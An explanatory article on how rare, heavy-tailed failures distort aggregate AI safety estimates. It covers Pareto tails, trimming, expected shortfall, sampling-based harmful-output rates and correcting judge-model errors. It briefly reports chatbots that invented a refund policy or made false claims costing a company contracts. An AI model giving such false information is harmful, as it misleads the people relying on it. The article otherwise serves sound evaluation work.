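# Rare catastrophic failures in aggregate AI safety estimates, and when transforming or trimming the data helps

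## How a few extreme failures come to decide an average

An aggregate safety estimate is one number that summarises an AI system's failures over many tests or uses. It is often an average loss, such as the dollars of damage a software agent causes per task, but it can also be a pooled failure rate, such as the share of all test questions to which a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. Developers use these estimates to compare models, and insurers need them to set prices. Each estimate has a target quantity, the true value it should approach as testing continues. The estimate can be far from its target even when every test runs as planned and the arithmetic is correct, because a few extreme failures may account for most of the harm, and a given round of testing may include none of them or more than its share.

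How much harm a system does depends on how often it fails and on the severity of each failure, meaning how much harm it causes. Expected loss is the long-run average harm per use, including uses that cause no harm. It equals the probability of a failure times the average severity. A system that fails once in 100 uses at an average cost of $300 has an expected loss of $3 per use. A system that fails once in a million uses, or 10,000 times less often, has the same expected loss if its failures cost $3 million on average.

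The average here is the mean, which is the sum of the losses divided by their number. The median is the middle loss when they are ranked by size. Suppose five failures cost $100, $110, $130, $160 and $10,000. The median is $130 and the mean is $2,100. If the last failure had cost $1 million instead, the median would still be $130, but the mean would be $200,100. *On Small Samples and the Use of Robust Estimators in Loss Reserving* (2010), a paper for actuaries, concludes that the sample average is, from the viewpoint of robust statistics, probably the worst estimator of the true mean, because a single outlier can move it by any amount. But the mean, unlike the median, gives the total loss when multiplied by the number of failures.

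### Heavy tails and the Pareto law

A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values are common enough to make up a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if the richest person alive joined a room of a thousand people, the average wealth in the room would depend almost entirely on that one person. The tallest person alive would barely change the room's average height, because height is not heavy-tailed.

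The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law, which takes its name from Vilfredo Pareto, who noticed that 80% of the land in Italy belonged to 20% of the people. For a loss X that is never smaller than some minimum m, the probability of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for every x from m upward.

The exponent α, called the tail index, sets how fast the probability of a loss larger than x falls as x grows. A smaller α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is about 32 times as rare when α = 1.5, but about 13 times as rare when α = 1.1. Each tenfold step up in size then adds 32% as much to the total as the step below it when α = 1.5, and 79% as much when α = 1.1. At α = 1 every step adds the same amount, and below 1 each step adds more than the one below it, so in both cases the total grows without limit and the mean is infinite.

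For α above 1 the mean is finite and easy to derive. The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under its curve of exceedance probabilities. From 0 to m that probability is 1, which gives an area of m. From m upward the integral of (m/x)^α comes to m/(α − 1). So

mean = m + m/(α − 1) = αm/(α − 1).

Setting the exceedance probability to one half gives the median, m × 2^(1/α).

A mean can be finite and still be hard to estimate. For α between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error is no longer justified. Taleb and Douady (2014) write in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* that the law of large numbers (the theorem by which sample averages approach the true mean) still operates in this range, but extremely slowly.

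### The agent-task example

In this hypothetical example, the true values follow from the assumptions, so we can see how far off an estimate is. An AI agent carries out 1,000,000 tasks and fails at 1 percent of them, or 10,000. The failures are independent, and the loss from each follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100. Everything else depends on the shape parameter α, and two values are enough to show the range.

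| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per failure | $300 | $1,100 |
| Median loss per failure | $159 | $188 |
| Expected loss per task | $3 | $11 |
| Expected total over the million tasks | $3 million | $11 million |
| Loss that one failure in 100 exceeds | $2,154 | $6,579 |
| Share of the expected total from the worst 1% of failures | 22% | 66% |

One agent costs nearly four times as much to run as the other, and the whole difference comes from the tail. The failure rates are identical and the medians differ by $29, so someone who read typical failure reports from the two agents would think them much alike.

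The shares in the bottom row come from a short derivation. Take the worst fraction q of failures. They are the ones above a threshold h, where (m/h)^α = q, so that h = m × q^(−1/α). Now, the losses above h follow a Pareto law of their own with the same α and with h as the minimum, because dividing (m/x)^α by (m/h)^α leaves (h/x)^α. Their mean is therefore αh/(α − 1). The worst fraction q contributes q times that amount to the overall mean, and dividing by the overall mean αm/(α − 1) leaves q × h/m. Substituting for h:

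share of the worst fraction q = q × q^(−1/α) = q^(1 − 1/α).

The minimum m cancels, so for a given q the share depends only on the tail index α. With q = 0.01, the share is 0.01^(1/3), or 22%, at α = 1.5 and 0.01^(1/11), or 66%, at α = 1.1. Taleb and Douady get the same 66% by direct integration. The worst 0.1% of failures, or ten of the 10,000, account for 10% of the expected loss at α = 1.5 and 53% at α = 1.1.

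### Whether AI losses look like this

The example is invented, and α = 1.1 may seem extreme. There is little direct evidence for or against it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, covers 1,498 incidents but grades severity in ordered ratings from 1 to 5. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so we can't calculate an expected loss from the grades. Perrier (2025) makes a theoretical argument in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, modelling a system that does no damage until a control parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, crosses a critical threshold, after which the damage jumps. Under certain assumptions about how the damage scales near the threshold, the losses have a Pareto-like tail. The result depends entirely on these assumptions, and Perrier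 notes that empirical data are scarce.

Insurers have begun to worry about the same possibility. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that from 2023 to 2025 an index of incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. The largest losses seem to have grown over about the same period. In a well-known case from 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims from Google's AI search feature, which had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues warn that rare, severe events could come to dominate expected loss if nobody controls tail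 risk.

In the agent-task example, suppose the failure rate falls by 80%, from 1% to 0.2%, while α falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Expected loss per task falls by only about a quarter, from $3 to $2.20, so the pooled failure rate would overstate the improvement.

Neighbouring fields have better records, and those records show heavy tails. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) traces about 80% of the losses in its set of incidents on decentralized protocols (software that runs on blockchains without a central operator) to fewer than 50 events. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues extracted more than 150 events with at least two victim organisations each from cyber-insurance claims of 2020–2024, and measured each event's size by a weighted count of its victims. Their best fit has a probability density exponent of 1.74.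 The tail index is one less, about 0.74, so events above a given size become only about 5.5 times as rare when that size is multiplied by ten.

A tail index below 1 implies an infinite mean if the power law holds at every size. The number of possible victims is finite, so the power law must fail above some size, and Henderson and colleagues' comparisons could not clearly separate a pure power law from alternatives with thinner tails. The 0.74 estimate is also for victims, not dollars. Even so, a tail index of 1.1 is not an extreme assumption by comparison for losses that spread through shared software.

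### Mostly too low, now and then far too high

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 tasks instead of a million, and about 100 of them fail. With α = 1.1, the true expected loss is $11 per task. Only about one failure in 2,000 costs more than $100,000, but by the share formula this worst 0.05% of failures accounts for half of the expected loss. About 95% of such tests contain no failure of that size, and their estimates average about $5.50 per task, half the true value.

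In the other 5% of tests, the sample includes at least one failure above $100,000. One such failure adds at least $10 to the estimated loss per task, and $110 on average, because failures above that threshold have a mean of $1.1 million and the test has 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who had been reporting $5 or $6 would suddenly report a figure in the tens or hundreds, even though the agent had not changed. With α = 1.5, the error is smaller. Failures above $10,000 account for a tenth of the expected loss, nine tests in ten contain none, and the estimates from those tests average $2.70, while the true value is $3.

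These low and high results balance. At α = 1.1, a 5% chance of an extra $110 is worth about $5.50, which makes up for the shortfall in the quiet tests. *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* (2012) can therefore introduce the sample mean as the natural unbiased estimator, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the sampling. But an evaluator usually runs the test only once, and a single run will most likely come out low.

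This happens because the distribution of losses is right-skewed, meaning that it has a long tail of large values. The mean of such a distribution is typically above its median because a few large values pull it up. In the agent-task example, 81% of failures cost less than the mean at α = 1.5, and 93% do at α = 1.1. Averaging many failures reduces the skew but does not eliminate it. To match the true mean, a sample needs its proportional share of very large losses, and for the largest ones that share is less than one event. For example, if a million-dollar failure occurs on average once in every twenty samples, most samples contain none and underestimate the mean, while the few that contain one overestimate it.

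Actuaries have long faced this problem. Fleming (2021), in *Yep, We're Skewed*, gives the example of Miami's yearly hurricane losses. The most likely loss in any one year is zero, but the average is above zero. He also simulated samples from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation ten times the mean. With 500 losses per sample, the most likely sample average was 85% of the true mean, and with 10,000 it was still 96%. The lognormal is a mild case because its variance is finite.

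Fleming thinks the same error occurs on a large scale in insurance markets. In years without a major disaster, prices fall below the level that expected losses justify, and after a shock they rise above it. Quarterly loss averages for an AI agent could well show the same pattern, with several reassuring quarters followed by one that looks like a sudden collapse in safety.

Samples also tend to understate how concentrated the losses are, which makes the danger harder for an evaluator to notice. Taleb and Douady simulated Pareto samples with α = 1.1, where the worst 1% of losses make up 66% of the true total. In samples of 10,000 losses, as many as the failures in the full agent-task example, the median measured share was 46%. In samples of 100 million, it was still 59%. Some of the people producing the estimates may also prefer low numbers. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game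 Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, point out that anyone who shares in the gains but not the losses, and is judged only by past results, has an incentive to hide risk in the tail, where it can stay out of the record for years.

### A car and 100 million good miles

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, is an early statement of the problem for AI agents. Most of it is about deliberately searching for failures, but the introduction and an appendix explain why ordinary averaging fails. In the paper's example, a self-driving car company decides that one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the car is worth deploying only if it has less than one such crash per 100 million miles.

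Suppose a good mile counts as +1, a crash counts as −100 million, and the car crashes on average twice per 100 million miles. Its true value is then 1 − 2 = −1 per mile, and it should stay off the road. The company test-drives it for 10 million miles. There is an 82% chance of no crash, which gives an estimate of +1. There is a 16% chance of one crash, which subtracts 10 per mile driven and gives an estimate of −9. Further crashes would give −19, −29 and so on, so the test cannot produce an estimate close to the true value.

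The appendix makes the argument general. Let J be the expected loss and Ĵ the average loss over n independent trials, and let every loss lie between 0 and a. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, then gives

P(J ≥ Ĵ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/a²).

To keep the chance of underestimating J by ε or more below δ, it is enough to have n ≥ a² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) trials. For losses between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 and a δ of 5%, that comes to about 15,000 trials, which is manageable. But n grows with the square of a. When the worst loss is 100 million times the ordinary range, the bound demands 10^16 times as many trips. (The paper prints this figure as a value of ε, evidently a misprint.)

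That number overstates the case somewhat. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, not the fact that crashes are rare. A loss of size a that occurs with a small probability p has a variance of about pa², so estimating the average loss to within about ε takes roughly pa²/ε² trials. With a = 10^8 and p = 10^−8, the extra factor is 10^8 rather than 10^16. The smaller factor hardly helps a company in practice, since it must still drive 100 million times as far as usual, but it agrees with the paper's introduction, where Uesato and colleagues say the manufacturer would need at least 100 million test miles.

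They then show that if each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in c/p trials is (1 − p)^(c/p), which approaches e^(−c) as p shrinks. They wrongly conclude that the chance of seeing no failure is still better than 50% after 2/p trials. Their own formula gives e^(−2), or about 13.5%. The chance falls to 50% after about 0.69/p trials, which is 69 million miles, not 200 million, for a car that crashes once in 100 million miles.

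The argument still holds after this correction. A company that stops at a tenth of 1/p trials will see no failure nine times in ten, and will then estimate the expected loss from crashes as zero, even though that loss may outweigh everything else. The two-outcome car is still easier to test in one respect than a system with Pareto losses, because its worst loss has a fixed size. A tester who knew roughly how rare crashes were could work out how much driving would be enough. Pareto losses have no maximum, so any test, however long, has probably missed larger and rarer failures, and at α = 1.1 those failures still contribute substantially to the average loss.

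Actuaries often make an average more stable by excluding the highest and lowest values. *On Small Samples and the Use of Robust Estimators in Loss Reserving* examines whether this practice is justified or merely convenient, since it may bias the result downward. In the agent-task example at α = 1.1, dropping the worst 1% of failures lowers the mean loss per failure from $1,100 to about $380. The new figure varies much less from one test to the next, but it understates the mean loss by a factor of nearly three.

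## Choosing the quantity the decision depends on

An estimate of $380 is far too low for the mean loss per failure, which is $1,100, but it is the mean of the cheapest 99% of failures. An operator whose insurer pays in full for any failure above $6,579 would want roughly $380, and would budget too much per failure if it used the full mean. Judging whether trimming, or any other remedy, has improved an estimate therefore requires choosing the target quantity first.

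### Five quantities from the same failures

The agent-task example has at least five reasonable targets. These are their true values over the million tasks:

| Target quantity | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% | Comparing releases whose failures are equally severe |
| Typical (median) loss per failure | $159 | $188 | Planning for an ordinary failure |
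| Expected loss per task | $3 | $11 | Pricing insurance; comparing releases in general |
| Expected shortfall of the worst 1% of failures | $6,463 | about $72,400 | Holding reserves |
| Chance of at least one loss above $1 million | about 1% | about 33% | Deciding whether to deploy at all |

The two agents have the same value in the top row, and the ratio between them grows with every row after that. The second agent's typical loss is 1.2 times the first's, its expected loss is 3.7 times as large, its expected shortfall is 11 times as large, and its chance of a million-dollar loss is about 33 times as high.

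The failure rate is the easiest of the five to measure. A test of 10,000 tasks will usually estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points of the true 1%. The failure rate is a good way to compare two releases of an agent if the severity of failures has stayed the same, but an evaluator who isn't sure of that should compare expected losses.

An insurer needs to base its premiums on the expected loss. At α = 1.5, an insurer that charges $3 per task collects $3 million over the million tasks and breaks even on average, before expenses. If it priced each of the 10,000 failures at the typical loss instead, it would collect $1.6 million. At α = 1.1, the same pricing would collect $1.9 million against expected claims of $11 million.

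Expected shortfall is the average loss among the worst stated share of cases. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on training agents under safety limits, gives the formula under the measure's other common name, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For the worst share q,

ES = (1/q) × ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, with τ running from 1 − q to 1,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the loss that a share τ of cases do not exceed. For Pareto losses, ES is the mean loss above the threshold h from the earlier share calculation, αh/(α − 1). With q = 0.01, that is 3 × $2,154 = $6,463 at α = 1.5 and 11 × $6,579, or about $72,400, at α = 1.1. The threshold alone, which financiers call the value-at-risk, would hide most of this difference, because it doesn't depend on how bad the losses beyond it are.

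The share also needs a denominator. In this example, the worst 1% of *tasks* consists of all the failures, so the expected shortfall over tasks is only $300 or $1,100.

A company that wants reserves for its hundred worst failures would set aside a hundred times the expected shortfall, about $650,000 at α = 1.5 and $7.2 million at α = 1.1. These reserves cover the worst failures only on average. If the company takes a year to run the million tasks, in one year out of a hundred the largest single failure will cost more than about $1 million at α = 1.5 and $28 million at α = 1.1.

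Suppose now that a loss above $1 million would bankrupt the operator. The decision to deploy then turns on the chance of even one such loss. With failure rate p and N tasks, the chance of at least one loss above x is

1 − (1 − p(m/x)^α)^N.

This is the only quantity in the table that depends on how much people use the agent. Increasing use from one million tasks to ten million raises it from 1% to about 10% at α = 1.5, and from 33% to 98% at α = 1.1. Older industries limit catastrophic failures per unit of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If the comparable limit for agents were one million-dollar loss per ten million tasks, the agent with α = 1.5 would meet it, since it causes one per 100 million, and the agent with α = 1.1 would exceed it, since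 it causes one per 2.5 million.

### Measures for models that answer differently each time

Chatbots add a complication, because a language model samples its output at random and can refuse a dangerous request nine times and comply on the tenth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore start from the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed query makes the model show a given behaviour when its output is sampled. Writing pᵢ for the elicitation probability of query i among n queries, they define three measures of deployment risk:

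- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the queries, max pᵢ.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ, or P(pᵢ > τ).
- Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one bad output appears when the model answers each query once, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Two hypothetical models show how these quantities can differ. Model A has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 on each of 10,000 queries. Model B has an elicitation probability of 0.6 on one query and zero on the rest. Their aggregate risks are similar, at 63% for A and 60% for B. But the worst-query risk is 6,000 times higher for B, and with τ = 0.5 the behaviour frequency is zero for A and one in 10,000 for B. A developer could eliminate B's risk by blocking a single query, but doing the same for A would barely reduce its risk.

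Worst-query risk suits a developer worried that one effective attack will spread among users. Aggregate risk suits a behaviour so harmful that a single instance would be a disaster. Neither can replace an expected loss, because each output is counted only as showing the behaviour or not, regardless of severity. Jones and colleagues mainly want to forecast all three quantities for deployments much larger than the test.

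### How often the choice changes the verdict

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around the training). They first took one greedy answer per request, generated by choosing the most probable next word or word fragment at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request from the model's probabilities. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

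| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who saw only the greedy answers might call four of these models safe, but after repeated sampling, two of those four have given a harmful answer to most of the requests. The models' ranking changes much less. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B started out safer than Qwen2.5-7B and lost that lead after 1,000 samples per request, but their table shows the two tied on greedy answers. The other three models keep their places.

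The 74% is easy to misread as the share of harmful answers. A request with an elicitation probability of only 0.0001 still has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The right-hand column matters for a persistent attacker, or for a service that receives the same sort of request thousands of times. For someone who asks once, the relevant figure is the average elicitation probability, which neither column gives. (Most of the paper is about estimating such small probabilities cheaply, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.)

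Judge errors could also inflate the column. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as harmful even if every answer were safe. The judge appears to be much better than this, at least on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because even if every flag behind that model's 17.9% were an error, the error rate would be about two in 100,000.

The expected number of bad answers is another quantity. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which averages one harmful output a day. A footnote in the paper treats this average as the chance of seeing at least one, but that chance is about 63% on a given day.

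Moving from a mean to a tail average changed less in *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models served as judges, and two of them were also among the 11. The paper compared each model's mean risk score with its average over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher tail average (3.78 against 3.50). These scores are on the paper's own logarithmic scale, so they are not amounts of harm. Abhishek and colleagues propose excluding any model whose tail average exceeds a fixed limit, whatever its mean. A limit of 3.6 would exclude Claude and admit Gemini.

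These two models are the only pair out of 55 whose order differs between the mean and the tail average, and the paper warns that some neighbouring models are statistically indistinguishable. The mean would therefore have ranked these 11 models nearly as well, although the paper presents the results as evidence that means conceal the worst behaviour. The tail average adds more when a buyer has an absolute limit in mind.

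In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. To check that averaging over ten safety tasks hadn't hidden severe weaknesses, they also computed worst-k summaries, which average only a model's k riskiest task scores. The reasoning models were less safe on every summary, but the gap grew from 2.9 points on the mean to 6.5 on the worst five tasks, 8.2 on the worst three and 11.3 on the single worst. Someone willing to accept a three-point loss of safety in exchange for better reasoning might not accept an eleven-point loss.

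The worst-1 figure is also the noisiest. The smallest safety task has 34 prompts, so one answer moves its score by about three points, and a task can rank worst partly through bad luck. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that choosing the worst cases and measuring them on the same trials makes them look worse than they are. Using half the trials to choose the cases and the other half to measure them removes this bias. It is hard to tell how much the bias affects Chen and colleagues' gap, because it applies to both groups of models and may partly cancel out.

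Reynolds also shows that a benchmark average can stay the same while individual items change, or while serious failures persist. Take 100 test items, each with a score between 0 and 1, and let δᵢ be the change in item i's score between two conditions, which could be two releases of a model. The net change is the average of the δᵢ, and the item movement is the average of their absolute values |δᵢ|. All three of these states have a net change of zero:

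- No item changes.
- Fifty items improve by 0.20 and fifty get worse by 0.20, so item movement is 0.20.
- No item changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 in both conditions.

An evaluator who sees only the stable average cannot tell which state the model is in. Item movement distinguishes the second state from the others, but not the first from the third, because a serious failure that persists involves no change. Reynolds confirmed this with simulated data whose true values were known. In a case like the third state, the estimated deterioration in the worst tenth of items was close to zero, while the estimated expected loss on those items was 0.79, against a true value of 0.80.

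Offsetting changes occur in real data. In a released dataset that adds irrelevant text to benchmark questions, Reynolds found a median absolute net change of 0.0068 across 32 comparisons, but a median item movement of 0.0678, about ten times as large. The comparisons share items and model families, and Reynolds makes no claim about how common such cases are. But they show that a stable mean doesn't establish that a new release is as safe as the old one.

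### One average or several figures

Even so, a single average has real advantages. It puts any set of systems in order, whereas several figures can conflict, as they did for Claude and Gemini. Expected losses also add up. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for turning evaluation evidence into deployment decisions, writes the expected loss from failures as

E[L] = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × E[severity, given harm].

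In the agent-task example, the middle factor is 1 because every failure costs at least $100. A safeguard that prevented all damage from half of the failures would halve the expected loss and leave the failure rate unchanged. If a company counts no loss twice, it can add up these expected losses across all its systems, and the sum is correct even if the systems fail together.

Tail figures don't add the way expected losses do. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total loss is $20,000 however their failures are related. But the chance of losing $2 million is 0.01% if they fail independently and 1% if they always fail together, for example because both depend on the same faulty tool. The expected total doesn't reflect this hundredfold difference.

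The main argument for reporting more than the average is that not everyone can make up for a large loss with gains elsewhere. An insurer with thousands of independent clients can offset one client's bad year against the others' good ones, but a company that goes bankrupt in its first year never earns the average return. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) makes a related point about agent workflows, where most runs cause almost no loss and a few cause large losses. It proposes a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of all outcomes that can give more weight to the worse ones.

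Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score for comparing agents. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would look good on average. They treat safety separately, as a hard constraint, so any decline counts.

Their safety score is itself an average, though. It is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its mean severity, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with high-severity violations on 1%. A high-severity violation counts four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas in the agent-task example at α = 1.1, one failure in a hundred causes at least 35 times the typical loss. Srivastava would reject the scale altogether, arguing that nobody should average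 ranked categories because they are not quantities.

Srivastava proposes reporting three figures separately. Expected loss is the average. Stressed loss is what the system would lose in a severe but plausible scenario, with the assumptions listed and no probability attached. Tail loss is a measure such as expected shortfall. For the agent-task example, a stress scenario might be a bad software update that makes 5,000 tasks fail at once. At $300 each, those failures would lose $1.5 million, half the expected total for the whole million tasks. Separating the figures seems right for decisions about survival, where a good average cannot make up for a loss that ends the company. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

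It also requires more data. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that estimating a tail average accurately by ordinary repeated sampling can take many complete runs, each requiring several model calls. Srivastava would allow a tail figure only where a defensible loss distribution supports it, and would otherwise report stress scenarios and upper bounds. In the agent-task example, a test of 10,000 tasks produces about 100 failures, so the worst 1% of them is a single failure. At α = 1.1, half of all such tests would put the expected shortfall below about $9,200, although the true figure is about $72,400.

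## Telling recording errors from real failures

When the worst of 100 failures decides an estimate, someone has to check that it happened and that the recorded loss is correct. Suppose the agent with α = 1.1 runs 10,000 tasks, and 99 of its 100 failures add up to $5.50 per task. The remaining loss is logged as 1,000,000. If that means $1 million, the estimate is $105.50 per task. If the logging tool recorded this loss in cents and the others in dollars, the loss was $10,000 and the estimate is $6.50. Deleting the entry would give $5.50 in either case.

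Survey statisticians distinguish representative from non-representative outliers. R. L. Chambers drew the distinction in 1986, and *Outlier Robust Imputation of Survey Data via Reverse Calibration* (Ren and Chambers, 2002) restates it. A representative outlier is a correct value far from the rest of the sample, with no reason to think that the unsampled part of the population lacks similar values. A non-representative outlier is either a gross error, such as a miscoded figure, which has no bearing on the unsampled part, or a correct value that is unique. Removing an error improves the estimate, but removing a representative outlier makes the estimate understate the risk, because the agent will go on causing million-dollar losses at the same rate.

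Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont explain why survey offices separate recording errors from real extreme values. Classical statistics is usually used to describe the bulk of a population, so an estimator can ignore outliers of every kind without harm. A business survey is used to estimate the total for all firms, including the largest. Survey staff correct measurement errors at a verification stage, so the outliers that remain are real, and an estimator that gives them very little weight can be badly biased. Expected loss is also a total, taken over all outcomes, so estimates of it can be biased in the same way.

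The size of an extreme entry is a poor guide to whether it is a recording error or a real failure. Suppose one loss entry in 1,000 has the cents error, which makes it 100 times too large. A false entry above some high value x then comes from a real loss above x/100, and such losses are 100^α times as common as losses above x. The ratio of false to true entries above x is therefore about 0.001 × 100^α. At α = 1.5 this is 1, so half of the extreme entries are errors. At α = 1.1 it is 0.16, so only about 14% are. Above $10,000 the ratio does not depend on x, so a $10 million entry is no more likely to be an error than a $100,000 one. A lower α means a heavier tail and a larger share of extreme entries that are real, so an evaluator who deletes them without checking will more often delete a real failure.

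### Checking an extreme record

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Trace the entry back to the transcript, the tool calls and the bill.
2. Check the units, and check that two reports of one failure haven't become two failures.
3. Run the task again under the same conditions.
4. Ask whether whatever caused the failure could recur in deployment.
5. Keep, correct or remove the entry by a rule written before anyone knew the result.
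6. Report the estimate with the entry and without it.

The third step, rerunning the task, can confirm a failure but can rarely rule one out. If the agent fails once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, so the original transcript is better evidence than a rerun in which the agent doesn't fail.

The rule has to be set before anyone sees the estimate, because the result affects how hard people look for errors. A developer who sees an estimate of $105.50 will search the log for a fault, but probably won't if the estimate is $5.50. If evaluators check only the largest entries, they find losses recorded as 100 times too large and miss those recorded as 100 times too small, which biases the estimate downward. A real $1 million loss logged as $10,000 would look unremarkable among the other failures. So the evaluator should also check a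 random sample of ordinary entries, including tasks logged as successes.

### When a model keeps the record

Many evaluations, including Angell and colleagues' test of harmful requests, use a judge model to record failures, and its mistakes can produce many recording errors. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs. In a million outputs, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 harmless outputs. The raw failure rate would be about 1,090 per million, about 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged outputs would be real failures.

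The same judge would estimate the failure rate in the agent-task example almost exactly. With 10,000 failures in a million tasks, it would miss 1,000 of them and wrongly flag 990 successes, for a raw rate of 0.999% against a true 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge's raw rate is too high below a certain true rate, which is 0.99% for this judge, and too low above it. A judge that has accurately estimated the rate of common failures may therefore be useless for rare ones.

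The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless outputs it flags). Then

observed rate = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ,

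and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

For the chatbot, (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) is 0.0001, the true rate. But that calculation uses the exact value of f, which nobody has in practice. Small errors in it have large effects:

| False-positive rate the evaluator assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8 per 1,000 | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 per 1,000 | 2.1 in 10,000 |
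| 1.0 per 1,000 (true) | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 per 1,000 | −0.1 in 10,000 |

Misjudging the false-positive rate by one flag in 10,000 harmless outputs either doubles the corrected rate or makes it negative, depending on the direction of the error. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate by only about an eighth.

Evaluators estimate s and f from a calibration set, a batch of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in terms of failures is approximately

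[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where p is the observed rate, n the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless outputs and failures in the calibration set. Take n = 1,000,000, m₀ = 10,000 and m₁ = 100. The three terms in the square bracket are then about 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹¹, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from f. The standard error is 3.5 in 10,000, for a true rate of 1 in 10,000. Reducing it to 0.2 in 10,000 would take about 3 million human labels, however many outputs the judge read. People labelling outputs at random, without any judge, would reach the same precision after 250,000.

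Calibration needs far fewer labels when failures are common. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge marks 30% of answers as correct, about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a pass-or-fail test. It converts a safety limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate, then lowers that limit to allow for chance errors, so that an unsafe model rarely passes. Suppose the safety limit is 5 failures in 10,000, and the test may pass a model exactly at that limit 5% of the time. With the calibration set above, and assuming it happened to give s and f correctly, a model would pass if the judge flagged fewer than about 0.93 outputs per 1,000. The judge flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, so even a model that never failed would normally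 be rejected.

Human labels alone would do better here. If people labelled 10,000 random outputs and passed any model with at most one failure, a model at the limit would pass 4% of the time and the chatbot 74% of the time. This fits Feng and colleagues' theory, in which the judge improves on direct human testing only if its error rates are low enough.

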